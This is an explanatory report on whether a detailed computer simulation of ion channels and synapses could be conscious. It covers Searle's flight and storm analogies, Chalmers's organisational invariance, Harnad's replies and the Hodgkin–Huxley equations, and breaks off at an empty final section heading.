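# Can simulated ion channels and synapses be conscious? Function and physical activity in brain simulation

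## Function, physical activity and simulation

When a nerve cell fires, pores in its outer membrane open and sodium ions (sodium atoms with a positive charge) pour in, raising the voltage across the membrane. A computer that simulates the cell stores this voltage as a number, and at the corresponding step its processor replaces the number with a higher one, such as −60 in place of −65. Charges shift inside the memory chip too, but they are not sodium ions and do not cross a membrane. "The neuron's voltage went up" is a fair description of both events. But an electrode in the cell would measure a voltage of that size, while the chip holds a pattern of charges that represents the voltage under a convention chosen by engineers.

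Suppose a computer did this accurately for every pore and every connection in a human brain. Would it have experiences, as the brain does, or does experience require the physical activity that the computer only calculates? The answer depends on what gives rise to consciousness, which researchers disagree about. The question also has practical importance, because Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, think it plausible that someone will build a mechanistic simulation of a whole brain, and they point out that this would raise questions about its moral status.

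### Neurons, spikes and experience

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives electrical signals and passes them on. Molecular pumps in its membrane push sodium out and potassium in. Some potassium leaks back out, which leaves the inside of a resting neuron roughly 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. This voltage difference is the membrane potential. An ion channel is a protein that forms a pore through the membrane and lets particular ions through when it is open. Some channels open when the voltage changes, others when a chemical binds to them.

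A spike, or action potential, is a brief rise and fall in a neuron's membrane potential. If incoming signals raise the potential far enough, voltage-sensitive sodium channels open, and the sodium that enters raises it further, which opens more of them. About a millisecond later these channels shut, potassium flows out through others, and the potential drops back. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses it makes the neuron release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, into a narrow gap. The chemical binds to receptors on the next cell, opens ion channels there and pushes that cell's potential up or down. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, a property called plasticity. A brain's full state therefore includes much more than which cells are firing. Linssen and Koene also include ion concentrations, the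 density of receptors and the chemical tags that alter how proteins work.

In this report, a system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Feeling pain and seeing red are examples. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from two other things often called consciousness. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, report and action, and self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as a subject. Subjective experience also differs from wakefulness and intelligence. People have experiences while dreaming, and a program's skill at chess does not settle whether it has experiences.

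### Organisation, substrate and grain

The functional organisation of a system is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, described without saying what the parts are made of. Part of a brain's functional organisation might be that a spike in cell A makes cell B more likely to fire, unless cell C has just fired. The substrate is the material and physical processes that implement the pattern. In a brain, it consists of fatty membranes, proteins, dissolved salts and the interactions among them.

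Every system has a functional organisation at many levels of detail, or grains. A brain can be described molecule by molecule, neuron by neuron, or only by what the whole organ does in response to its inputs. Chandaria and colleagues compare moving to a coarser grain with describing a gas by its temperature and pressure, which can be the same for a vast number of different arrangements of molecules. They then ask what the critical level is for any given theory of consciousness, meaning the coarsest level of description that still keeps everything relevant to experience.

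The claim that a simulation has "the same organisation" as a brain is incomplete without a stated level of detail. A program that stores one voltage per neuron may match the brain neuron by neuron but contain nothing that corresponds to an individual ion channel.

### Simulation, implementation, duplication

A simulation is a process whose states people interpret as standing for the states of another system, and whose changes track that system's changes. The interpretation is essential. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz 2026) uses the running example of a program that fills a grid with zeros, ones and twos and updates each square based on its neighbours. The program simulates a forest fire if people interpret the numbers as bare ground, trees and burning trees, but the same program simulates an epidemic if they interpret them differently.

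To implement a computation, a physical system must have states that correspond to the computation's states, and it must move from one to the next as the computation prescribes. This has to hold for inputs the system never receives as well as for those it does, so implementation depends partly on counterfactuals, which are facts about what the system would have done had its input or state been different. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, include counterfactuals because without them one could record a single run of almost any object and then devise a code under which the recording matches the computation. They also think that implementation by itself is too weak to matter for consciousness, and that the corresponding states must be real divisions in the system that affect how it responds when disturbed, not groupings that exist only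 in an observer's code.

Duplication requires more than matching structure. For Brinz, a duplicate must have the same relevant measurable properties as the original, and the same relevant causal processes must drive it. The forest fire example shows why both conditions are needed. A laptop running the grid program meets neither, because nothing in it burns and no fire spreads through heat. If students put candles on a chessboard, and light and remove them according to the rules, the candles really burn, but the students spread the fire. If they instead pack matches closely together and light the one in the middle, heat spreads the fire without their help, so the matches duplicate the forest fire by Brinz's standard.

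A heart shows how simulation, implementation and duplication differ. A computer model simulates a heart when its numbers for pressure, volume and flow rise and fall as the real quantities would. The computer also implements the computation that solves the model's equations, but it moves no blood. The heart's working cycle can be described as a rule: fill, close the inlet, eject, and eject more if more blood came in. A mechanical pump implements this rule if its own chambers and valves go through these steps and would eject more after a surge of inflow, even if no surge ever occurs. It also pumps blood, but with a motor instead of muscle. A transplanted heart is a duplicate because it pumps blood with the same kind of muscle, driven by the same kind of ion channels.

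The distinction between a pump and a transplant depends on which properties one counts as relevant. Brinz also classes artificial hearts as duplicates, with respect to models of fluid flow. The hearts that researchers have printed from human tissue cannot pump, but they duplicate the organ's anatomy. Calling something a duplicate always requires saying in what respect, and there is no agreement on which respects matter for consciousness.

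Simulating a brain is very different from duplicating one. Brinz uses the example of a model of the mammalian cortex and thalamus that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008, with a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. It has more than two billion linked differential equations, and a cluster of 60 processors was enough to simulate it. A duplicate relative to the same model would need vast numbers of components with the electrical properties of real neurons and synapses, wired in the right way. These components would have to produce spikes by transporting ions, and the synapses among them would have to change strength under the control of dopamine and enzymes.

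### What consciousness might depend on

Computational functionalists hold that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the substrate. Functionalists in general define a mental state by its causal role, much as one might define a heart as whatever pumps the blood, and computational functionalists add that these roles are roles in information processing. On this view, a perfect digital simulation of a brain would be conscious, provided the computer implements the brain's computation. The forum essay *Is the mind a program?* distinguishes the theoretical claim that an arbitrarily faithful simulation would be conscious from the practical claim that a coarser simulation would have the same experience as the brain while running at the brain's own speed on a computer that fits on the Earth's surface. Someone can accept the theoretical claim without accepting the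 practical one.

Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on biological properties of brains or living bodies. The philosopher John Searle, who also argued that simulating a mind does not produce one, regards consciousness as a feature of the brain, as digestion is a feature of the stomach. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties it to the way an organism regulates its own body and keeps itself alive. Chandaria and colleagues, including Seth, describe a weaker and a stronger form of this view. In the weaker form, biology matters because only a biological substrate can carry the required functional organisation. In the stronger form, the biological mechanisms matter in their own right. In either case, a digital simulation would not be conscious because it would calculate the relevant processes without having them, but an artificial system that had them might be.

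Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a system's intrinsic cause-effect structure, meaning the ways in which the present state of its physical parts constrains their own past and future states. A quantity written Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure there is. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, explain that a piece of matter qualifies as conscious only if it is more integrated, as a whole over and above its parts, than any other piece that overlaps with it, at whichever grain makes the integration greatest. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply this to a simulation that goes down to the biophysics of synapses. They argue that the analysis must look at the computer's transistors, not the simulated neurons, and they suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny units with very low Φ. On this view,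 the simulation would not have the brain's consciousness. This is a prediction from the theory's principles, since nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, as Barrett and colleagues stress. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), however, a silicon brain with a causal structure very like that of a natural brain would be conscious as we are.

### Behaviour, organisation and experience

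People who ask whether a brain simulation "works" may be asking whether it behaves like a brain, whether it implements the brain's organisation, or whether it has experience. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs and still differ in organisation. Kanai and Ma describe a machine with two internal bits, $x$ and $y$. At each step it takes in one bit, $u$, and outputs $x$. Then, simultaneously, $x$ takes the old value of $y$, and $y$ becomes 1 if the old $x$ and $u$ differ, and 0 if they match. A table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs would behave identically. But flipping $y$ inside the machine flips the next output and every second output after it, because the change keeps circulating between the two bits. The table has no part that does what $y$ does, so there is nothing in it to flip.

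Consciousness can also be present without showing in behaviour. Chandaria and colleagues cite complete locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is conscious and keeps the brain organisation associated with consciousness, but shows no outward sign of either.

To find out whether a simulation implements the brain's organisation, one has to look inside the computer and ask what would happen if its states or inputs were different. Kanai and Ma do not think the answer is obvious for an ordinary digital computer. Whether it has the right organisation depends on how its hardware and program fit together, and calling it a simulation does not settle the question.

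Even if a simulation reproduces the brain's organisation, whether it has experience is a further question. Kanai and Ma prove that if a system's intrinsic causal organisation, described at the right grain, determines whether and how it is conscious, then any two systems with the same organisation are alike in consciousness. They say that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the premise is true and on what counts as the organisation. A computational functionalist accepts the premise and takes the organisation to be computational. A biological naturalist can grant that a simulation behaves like a brain and performs the brain's computation, and still deny that it feels anything. A proponent of IIT can do the same, because in IIT the computer's consciousness depends on how its transistors affect one another.

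## A flight simulator does not fly: the argument from analogy

In 1980 John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man runs one and still understands none of the Chinese.

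Searle also answered the objections he had heard, including one that he credited to researchers at Berkeley and MIT and called the brain simulator reply. In this scenario, a program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads a story and answers questions about it. At the level of the synapses, the program would not differ from her brain, so anyone who denied that the machine understood the story would apparently have to deny that she did.

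Searle thought this an odd thing for a believer in artificial intelligence to say, because the appeal of treating the mind as a program was that one could study it without knowing how brains work. He then changed the example so that the man operates a large set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to turn, and after the right "firings" the answer comes out. The man does not understand Chinese, and Searle found it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together do. He added that the man could memorise the layout and carry out the firings in his imagination, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Searle argued that the program simulates the wrong thing, because it copies the formal structure of the firings but leaves out the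 brain's causal powers, in particular its power to produce states that are about something, such as a belief that it is raining.

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) defends the view that Searle found absurd. Chalmers argues that if the room contains a slip of paper for every neuron, the slips affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do, and that pattern is physically present, however clumsy the arrangement. The man only makes sure that each state leads to the right next one. Any understanding or experience would belong to the whole system, even if he had memorised it. Chalmers sees no more reason for the man to share it than to share the experiences of an ant that crawled into his skull.

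So the pipes mostly persuade people who already doubt that such a system could have a mind. Searle's other argument depends less on that intuition. He argued that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated five-alarm fire to burn down the neighbourhood or a simulated rainstorm to drench us. He applied the point to pain and love as well, so it covers experience. He also pointed out that simulating lactation produces no milk and simulating photosynthesis produces no sugar. In a later interview, *John Searle*, he said that even if a computer simulated the digestion of pizza down to every molecule or subatomic particle, nobody would stuff a pizza into it. This example is useful because it answers the natural reply that the simulation only needs more detail.

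### From storms to flight

The flying version of the argument goes back at least to *Minds, Machines and Searle*, by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1989). Harnad imagines that engineers had computers before they had aeroplanes. They put everything they know about lift and drag into a program and test simulated designs until one works. They then build that design, and it flies on its first outing. The program contained all the relevant principles of flight, but only the aeroplane left the ground. Harnad thinks that a program simulating a Chinese speaker's comprehension likewise doesn't comprehend Chinese, but that a device built on the principles of a successful simulation would.

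Others have made the flight argument more briefly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that a fast enough computer could in principle implement a human mind, and a critic in Times Higher Education responded by asking whether a simulation of Superman flies. Storms are still a more common example. In *Rain and the brain*, Morris complains of constantly hearing them used as a "gotcha" against materialists.

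Flight is also used to argue that computers could be conscious. Birds and aeroplanes are made of different materials and both really fly, so perhaps brains and computers can both really be conscious. Kastrup (2023), in *AI won't be conscious, and here is why*, grants that experience outside biology is logically possible, but points out that a teapot in orbit around Saturn is logically possible too. He asks whether the comparison with flight gives a good reason to take the idea of conscious computers seriously.

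The two uses are compatible. An aeroplane flies without feathers or muscle, so flight does not require a bird's materials. It does require something to stay up in the air, which a computer running a flight simulation does not do. Flight is therefore a better comparison than rain for someone who doubts that simulations are conscious. Rain has to be water, so the storm example invites the complaint that the sceptic is attached to one material. A sceptic who chooses flight can accept that machines made of many materials could be conscious and still deny that calculating a brain's activity is enough.

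### The premise the argument needs

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A computer simulation of a flight reproduces the pattern of the flight, but nothing flies.
2. A computer simulation of a brain reproduces the pattern of the brain's activity.
3. Consciousness is like flight and unlike calculation: it depends on physical activity that the simulating computer lacks.
4. Therefore, a computer simulation of a brain is not conscious.

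People who use the analogy rarely state the third premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. If we replace the brain with a pocket calculator and consciousness with adding, it is still true that a simulated flight does not fly and that the simulation reproduces the calculator's pattern of activity. But the simulated calculator can add, so it would be wrong to conclude that it cannot. With the third premise, the flight example adds nothing to the proof, because if consciousness depends on physical activity that the computer lacks, it already follows that the computer is not conscious.

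Searle's wording makes this step easy to miss. Reichert (2026), in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, quotes a later passage in which Searle compares believing that a model of consciousness is conscious with believing that a model of London's rainstorms will make people wet: "It is the same mistake in both cases." Reichert finds two ways to read this. It may mean that a simulation of consciousness is not consciousness. No functionalist denies that, and it is true by definition if "simulation" means a fake. Or it may mean that a simulation of a brain is not a brain and therefore is not conscious. This second reading assumes that functionalists are wrong, because they do not think a system has to be a brain to be conscious.

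*Another Objection to the Turing Test*, a teaching page from Grinnell College, reports two definitions of "simulation" from a writer named Copeland. In the first, a simulation lacks essential features of the original. In the second, it is exactly like the original except that someone produced it in a non-standard way. Calling a program a brain simulation does not settle which definition it meets, because that depends on which features of a brain are essential to having experiences.

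To see what a simulator has and what it lacks, suppose an autopilot program flies an aeroplane around a storm, and a computer on the ground simulates the whole flight using the same program.

| Property | In the aeroplane | In the simulator | Does the simulator really have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Air pushes the wings up | A number stands for the force | No |
| Height | The aeroplane is 10,000 metres up | A number stands for the height | No |
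| Fuel burnt | Kerosene burns in the engines | A number for the fuel goes down | No |
| Route calculation | The program works out a course around the storm | The program works out the same course by the same steps | Yes |
| Order of decisions | The program turns north because of the storm, then delays its descent because of the turn | The program makes the same choices in the same order, each for the same reason | Yes |

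The computer uses energy and has a height, but its electricity use does not track the simulated aeroplane's fuel consumption, and it stays on the desk when the simulated aeroplane climbs. A real aeroplane could fly the simulator's route if someone radioed it to the pilot, but the simulated lift could not hold that aeroplane up. Harnad makes the same distinction between the parts of a thermostat. A computer could replace the part that compares the temperature with the setting and decides whether to switch on the heating, but it could not replace the thermometer or the furnace.

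A flight simulator does not fly, because it generates no lift, but it can still calculate a route. For a simulated brain, the question is whether experience is more like lift or more like route calculation.

A sceptic might also reject the last two rows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a view that Searle called weak AI, on which computers only simulate thought and even their calculation is "as-if". Searle pointed out that a computer that prints 4 in answer to "2 plus 2" has no idea that 4 means four. That is surely true of today's calculators, but it is a point about understanding rather than calculation. In the same article, Searle wrote that his adding machine could calculate, although it had no states that were about anything. Alexander Lerchner has developed a more radical objection, that voltages count as a computation only under someone's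 interpretation. If so, the simulator would not calculate even the route in its own right.

### Chalmers on which properties survive

Chalmers offers a general test for deciding which row a property belongs in. He begins with what he calls a system's causal topology, meaning the pattern of interaction among its parts, without regard to what the parts consist of or how the connections between them work. Take three nerve cells, A, B and C, with the rule that B fires at the next step exactly when A is firing and C is not. If 1 stands for firing and 0 for silence, the rule is

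$$B_{t+1} = 1 \text{ exactly when } A_t = 1 \text{ and } C_t = 0.$$

Three electrical relays that switch one another by this rule have the same causal topology as the cells. A system has a causal topology at many levels of detail. For minds, Chalmers uses a level fine enough to determine what causes behaviour. In a brain, he takes this to be the level of neurons or a coarser one.

A property is an organisational invariant if every change that preserves the causal topology also preserves the property. In symbols, if $T(x)$ is the causal topology of a system $x$, then $P$ is an organisational invariant when

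$$T(x) = T(y) \;\Rightarrow\; P(x) = P(y)$$

for any two systems $x$ and $y$. Chalmers lists the changes he has in mind. One can move the system somewhere else, stretch or shrink it, replace small parts with others that do the same local job, or replace the links between parts, as when an electrical link takes over from a mechanical one in a telephone exchange. He also allows any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction alone.

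Most properties can be lost even when a system keeps its causal topology, the pattern of interaction among its parts. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as it had in the air, but it is no longer flying. If someone gradually replaces the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern, at some point the system stops breaking down food and is no longer digesting. Chalmers also gives the example of a tube of toothpaste. Squashing it into a ball or filling it with peanut butter may preserve its causal topology, but it is no longer a tube of toothpaste. These properties also depend on things such as height, chemistry or shape.

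Chalmers holds that minds are an exception, and he argues separately for two groups of mental properties. The first group, which he calls psychological properties, includes learning, perception and belief. Following David Armstrong and David Lewis, he takes these to be defined by what causes them and what they cause. Learning, for example, is roughly changing one's later behaviour in suitable ways as a result of what has happened. A system with the same causal topology has all the same internal causes and effects, so it has the same psychological properties. He excludes properties that depend on the outside world. Someone who knows that it is raining would stop knowing it if moved somewhere dry.

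He does not think this argument works for experience, because a feeling of pain is not just whatever plays a certain causal role. His case for including experience depends on a thought experiment in which silicon circuits gradually replace a subject's neurons. He argues that it would be absurd for the subject's experience to change in a way the subject could never notice.

The last step connects causal topology with computers. Chalmers describes a system by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and a rule that gives each part's next state from the present states of all the parts and any input. He calls such a description a combinatorial-state automaton, and the rule for B above is a small piece of one. Any physical system that implements the brain's description shares the brain's causal topology, and so has every organisational invariant of the brain. This requires each part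 to have only a finite number of relevant states. Chalmers thinks that is a safe assumption for brains, since biological noise would drown out any process that depended on the tenth decimal place of a voltage.

Chalmers replies to the flight simulator argument that a running simulation is a physical process, in which circuits and voltages really affect one another. If its designers have built it appropriately, it shares the causal topology of the system it simulates, so it replicates that system's organisational invariants and only simulates its other properties. A computer model of a hurricane is not a hurricane because a hurricane requires wind and air, but Chalmers sees no such obvious obstacle to a simulated mind being a mind.

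This explains how someone can accept everything Searle says about fires and pizza and still expect a simulated brain to have a mind. But the part about experience rests entirely on the replacement argument. If that argument fails, Chalmers has shown that a simulated brain would learn, perceive and believe, with these words defined by causes and effects, but not that it would feel anything.

### Harnad's furnace

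In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) replies to Chalmers. He accepts that a computation can explain how nearly any physical system works, whether a galaxy, a gall bladder or a mind, but he rejects the claim that performing the right computation is enough to have a mind. A computer model of a furnace may explain the furnace completely, but it can heat only a simulated house, not a real one.

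His main example is the solar system. A program can reproduce the planets' movements and gravitational attraction to any precision, but nothing in the computer orbits anything or pulls on anything as the sun pulls on the Earth. The computer has its own causes and effects. It is a physical system that obeys differential equations, but the wrong ones, because they describe charges in circuits instead of masses in space.

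Harnad concludes that Chalmers confuses two relations that the word "mirror" can describe. A program mirrors the planets formally, because people can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for planets. The equation $x^2 + y^2 = r^2$ mirrors a circle in the same way, but it is not round. The second relation is physical instantiation, which requires a system to have the relevant causal properties. An artificial heart has the properties needed to pump blood, while a computational heart only has symbols that people can interpret as blood being pumped.

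According to Harnad, people make this mistake about minds because only the subject can detect feeling. Brains also produce behaviour and have internal activity, such as spikes and secretions, but any observer with the right instruments can detect both. Anyone can see that nothing is moving in a simulation of the planets, but nobody can see that feeling is missing from a simulated brain. If feeling is a physical property like motion, and a computer program reproduces all of a person's behaviour without it, the program will make the same reports of feeling as the person, but its reports will be false.

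Harnad bases his case on a view he calls dynamism, that some physical properties may be essential to feeling, beyond the performance of a computation. This is weaker than what he calls "neuralism", the view that the brain's own biochemical properties are essential. He does not assume that feeling requires neurons, and a synthetic device might have the necessary properties. He also doubts that a computer could produce even human behaviour without a good deal of non-computational machinery, because sensing and moving are physical processes and he thinks they make up most of what the brain does. But his objection to Chalmers would stand even if a computer in a robot body behaved exactly like a person for a lifetime.

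The charge of confusing two relations is less damaging than it looks. Chalmers claims that the circuits affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do, which is a claim about physical causes, not about symbols that someone has to interpret. Whether an ordinary computer meets that condition is a further question. Even if one does, Harnad could agree that the pattern is physically present and still say that the causes are of the wrong kind. They are clearly the wrong kind for a planet's orbit, which requires mass and motion, but nobody knows which kind feeling requires.

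Feelings are invisible from outside, so people could wrongly believe that a simulation feels or wrongly believe that it does not. Harnad claims only that a simulation without feeling remains possible, and that Chalmers cannot rule it out by stipulating that behaviour stays the same. This is enough to reject a proof that simulated brains are conscious, but not to show that they are not conscious.

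### Hurricanes and calculators

Chandaria and colleagues (September 2026) analyse the storm argument in terms of levels of description. They say that to simulate something is to extract its abstract mathematical relationships and discard the material. Simulating a hurricane discards the water and moving air that make it a hurricane. But if a programmer simulates a desktop calculator down to its logic gates and a user types in 2 + 2, the simulation gives 4. It has performed an addition rather than merely described one, so a simulated calculator is a real calculator. They draw the same contrast between a digital tikka masala, which nobody can eat, and digital currency, which people use to pay for things.

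Their notation makes the condition exact. Let $g$ be the function that takes each complete physical state of a system to the state of the algorithm it is running. Many physical states go to the same algorithmic state, because silicon chips and brass gears can run the same algorithm. A property $P$ depends only on the algorithm if, for all physical states $s$ and $s'$,

$$g(s) = g(s') \;\Rightarrow\; P(s) = P(s').$$

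Addition satisfies this condition, but being wet does not, because a wet system and a dry one can be in the same algorithmic state. A simulation that runs the same algorithm keeps every property that satisfies the condition, but not necessarily any others. A simulated brain is like the hurricane if consciousness requires biochemistry, and like the calculator if consciousness consists in information processing. Chandaria and colleagues conclude that Searle's argument proves nothing either way, because it assumes which level matters. They credit Seth, a biological naturalist, with a similar argument, so functionalists are not the only ones who reach this conclusion.

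The complaint is much older. Conscious Entities' *Dancing pixies* (2009), a blog post, objects that choosing rain as the example assumes that consciousness, like rain, depends on its material, which the computational view denies. Its counterexample is a letter written on a computer, which nobody calls a simulated letter, even if the writer emails it and no one prints it.

People made calculators, money and letters for their own purposes, and a string of digits is money only because people treat it as money. Minds may be different, since a toothache does not depend on anyone's treating it as one. So the calculator shows that some simulations are the real thing, but it is no evidence that a simulated brain would be. The storm argument still needs a reason to class experience with the weather.

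Consciousness could also differ from both the hurricane and the calculator, and be more like pumping blood or flying, which machines can do but calculations cannot. The critic in Times Higher Education accuses Bostrom of overlooking this possibility, because even if a mind does not need neurons, it does not follow that a mind is software. Chandaria and colleagues leave room for it, since they divide the physical level below the algorithm into several functional levels, and some theories place consciousness on one of those. Harnad's dynamism is another view of this kind. A sceptic who takes this position has to say which physical process experience requires, but does not have to explain what is special about carbon.

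### Wet inside the simulation

Another reply to Searle is that simulated rain does make things wet, inside the simulation. Kanai and Ma develop this reply by arguing that simulated water can play water's causal roles within its own domain. A virtual body floats or sinks in it, salt dissolves in it, and the body registers that it is getting colder. They argue that it doesn't matter whether the computer is wet, because the relevant question is which set of causal relations one is talking about.

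The reply depends on what "wet inside the simulation" means. It may mean that the part of the program representing rain changes the part representing a coat in the way that rain changes a coat. That is true, but it is equally true of everything else on Searle's list. The simulated fire burns the simulated neighbourhood, and the simulated aeroplane flies through the simulated sky. Harnad already grants this when he says that a simulated furnace heats a simulated house. If this were enough for real wetness, it would also be enough for real flight, which would defeat the sceptic's argument but also erase the distinction between flying and calculating.

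Alternatively, it may mean that a simulated person standing in the rain feels wet. But this assumes that the simulated person is conscious, which is what the reply was supposed to support. Reichert makes essentially this point in a footnote, saying that whether the people in a simulation could rightly call their rain wet depends on whether one accepts computational functionalism, and perhaps on whether "wet" refers to an experience or a physical property of water.

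So the reply cannot show that a simulated brain would be conscious, but it does expose a weakness in the storm comparison. When people say that a simulated storm leaves them dry, they are testing for an effect on bystanders, and experience is not such an effect. A woman who dreams of rain has a real experience, although her brain gets no wetter. The absence of water in a computer is therefore irrelevant to whether anything in it feels wet, and the sceptic needs to identify something else that is missing.

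### The burden of proof

The analogy does show that simulating a thing does not automatically produce it, which is enough to defeat some arguments people have actually made. Conscious Entities (2014) summarises a case for machine consciousness by a writer named O'Brien, who assumes that the world consists of physical processes and that a computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as one likes. These assumptions do not show that a computer can produce consciousness, any more than they show that it can produce rain. O'Brien sees the problem and answers that simulation fails to produce physical realities but seems to work for abstract things. That answer needs the further assumption that consciousness is relevantly like an abstract thing.

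Anyone who claims that an accurate enough brain simulation would be conscious must therefore give a reason to think that experience depends only on organisation. Chalmers accepts this burden, which is why he needs the replacement argument. To rule out conscious simulations, one must give a reason to think that experience depends on something more, and Searle's examples of fires and storms do not provide one. Someone who says only that the question is open, as Reichert does, does not have to give either reason.

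Kanai and Ma hold that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious must identify a structure that matters for consciousness and that the simulation lacks. That is a fair demand on a sceptic who agrees that experience depends on a system's causal organisation. A biological naturalist rejects this assumption, which Kanai and Ma acknowledge is another way to resist their conclusion, but still has to say what experience depends on instead. "Biology" is too vague an answer, as is "it is only a simulation". A better answer would name something that happens in a living neuron and that the computer only represents with numbers, such as sodium ions crossing a membrane, and explain why experience requires it.

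## An ion channel and a synapse, in a cell and in a computer

Tracing a voltage rise of a tenth of a millivolt, first in a patch of membrane and then in a processor that simulates it, can show how sodium ions crossing a membrane differ from the numbers that represent them.

### Gates, ions and transmitters

The sodium channels that produce spikes have positively charged segments. At rest the inside of the cell is negative and attracts these segments, which keeps the pore shut. When the inside becomes less negative, the segments shift outwards and the pore opens. Sodium then enters because it is much more concentrated outside the cell, so random motion carries more ions in than out, and because the negative interior attracts it. Thousands of ions can pass through one open channel in a millisecond. Soon another part of the protein plugs the pore from the inside, and the channel cannot open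 again until the voltage has come back down.

The membrane between the channels is a thin film of fat with salt water on either side. Ions can hardly cross it, so it holds charges apart like a capacitor, and the membrane potential is the voltage across it. Each sodium ion that enters cancels one unit of the excess negative charge on the inner face, which is enough to raise the voltage.

The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out much of this from the squid's giant nerve fibre, when nobody knew how thick the membrane was or what it was made of. In *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (1952), they reported that the sodium conductance (how easily sodium gets through) could grow about 2.7-fold when the voltage changed by only 4 millivolts. If the electric field moved a part with a single charge, the same growth would take about 25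 millivolts, so they concluded that the moving part behaves as though it had about six charges.

A chemical synapse works in more stages. When a spike reaches the end of a fibre, it opens calcium channels there. Calcium flows in and causes tiny bags of neurotransmitter, called vesicles, to fuse with the outer membrane and empty into the gap between the two cells. Many of the receptors on the other side are ion channels. The transmitter binds to them and changes their shape, which opens a pore. Sodium entering through the pore raises the cell's potential, while chloride usually holds it down. Then the transmitter comes loose, enzymes or transporters clear it away, and the pores close.

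### The equations

Hodgkin and Huxley summarised the membrane's electrical behaviour in a set of equations that neuroscientists still use. For a patch with the same voltage throughout, the main one is

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = I - g_{Na}m^3h(V-E_{Na}) - g_K n^4(V-E_K) - g_L(V-E_L).$$

$V$ is the membrane potential and $t$ is time, so $dV/dt$ is how fast the potential changes. $C$ is the capacitance, the amount of charge that a square centimetre of membrane stores per volt. $I$ is any current that an experimenter injects. The other three terms are currents of sodium (Na), potassium (K) and a small leak (L) of chloride and other ions. They count as positive when positive charge leaves the cell, so the equation subtracts them.

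Each $g$ is a conductance. For sodium and potassium, it is the maximum conductance, reached when all the channels of that type are open. Each $E$ is a reversal potential, the voltage at which the concentration difference and the electric field push the ions equally hard in opposite directions, so that as many ions enter the cell as leave it. The further $V$ is from $E$, the larger the current.

The letters $m$, $h$ and $n$ stand for numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the gates. Sodium channels open as $m$ rises and become blocked as $h$ falls, and potassium channels open as $n$ rises. Each number changes by a rule of the same form:

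$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha_m(1-m) - \beta_m m.$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the rate at which closed gates open and $\beta_m$ the rate at which open gates close, and both depend on $V$. The voltage therefore moves the gates, the gates change the currents, and the currents change the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical reason for the fourth power of $n$. Potassium might cross the membrane only where four particles are all in the right position. If each is there with probability $n$, all four are there with probability $n^4$. They warned that this was unlikely to be a correct picture of the membrane. They also thought a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the slow start of the potassium current better, but not by enough to justify the extra complication.

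The model still works well. According to the textbook chapter *The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the action potential*, Hodgkin and Huxley calculated that a spike would travel along the fibre at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The calculated spikes peaked slightly too sharply and started from a rise of about 6 millivolts, whereas the real fibre needed about 10. The equations also leave out the small current that the channel's charged segments produce when they move.

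Nothing in these equations corresponds to an individual channel. At rest $m^3h$ is about 0.00009, so roughly one sodium channel in 11,000 is open, but the model does not specify which ones. To simulate single channels, modellers use other equations, in which each channel switches at random between open and closed states.

For a synapse, a common model is

$$I_{syn} = g_{syn}(t)\,(V-E_{syn}), \qquad g_{syn}(t) = g_{max}e^{-t/\tau}.$$

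The conductance $g_{syn}$ jumps to $g_{max}$ when a signal arrives, then falls to 37% of its peak after a time $\tau$. *Response of gonadotropin‐releasing hormone neurons from female mice to dynamic‐clamp‐simulated GABAergic conductances* (2026) uses this model for synapses that release GABA, a transmitter that inhibits most adult neurons. The peak conductance is between 1 and 10 nanosiemens, $\tau$ is 7 or 10 milliseconds, and the reversal potential is −36.5 millivolts. At a membrane potential of −65 millivolts, a 5-nanosiemens synapse initially passes about 140 picoamperes into the cell. If the voltage stayed the same and $\tau$ were 7 milliseconds, it would pass about 50 picoamperes after 7 milliseconds.

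The reversal potential of −36.5 mV is above the resting voltage, so GABA raises the voltage of these cells. In a living cell, the direction of the change depends on the ion concentrations on the two sides of the membrane. The model uses one constant in place of those ions.

The model simplifies the sending side even more. In *Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends*, a spike in the sending cell sets a variable to 1 for one millisecond, and two more equations turn this pulse into a conductance that rises and falls. The variable stands in for calcium entering the cell, vesicles fusing and transmitter drifting across the gap. A more detailed program could have equations for each of these stages, but it would still release no transmitter.

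### A tenth of a millivolt in the membrane

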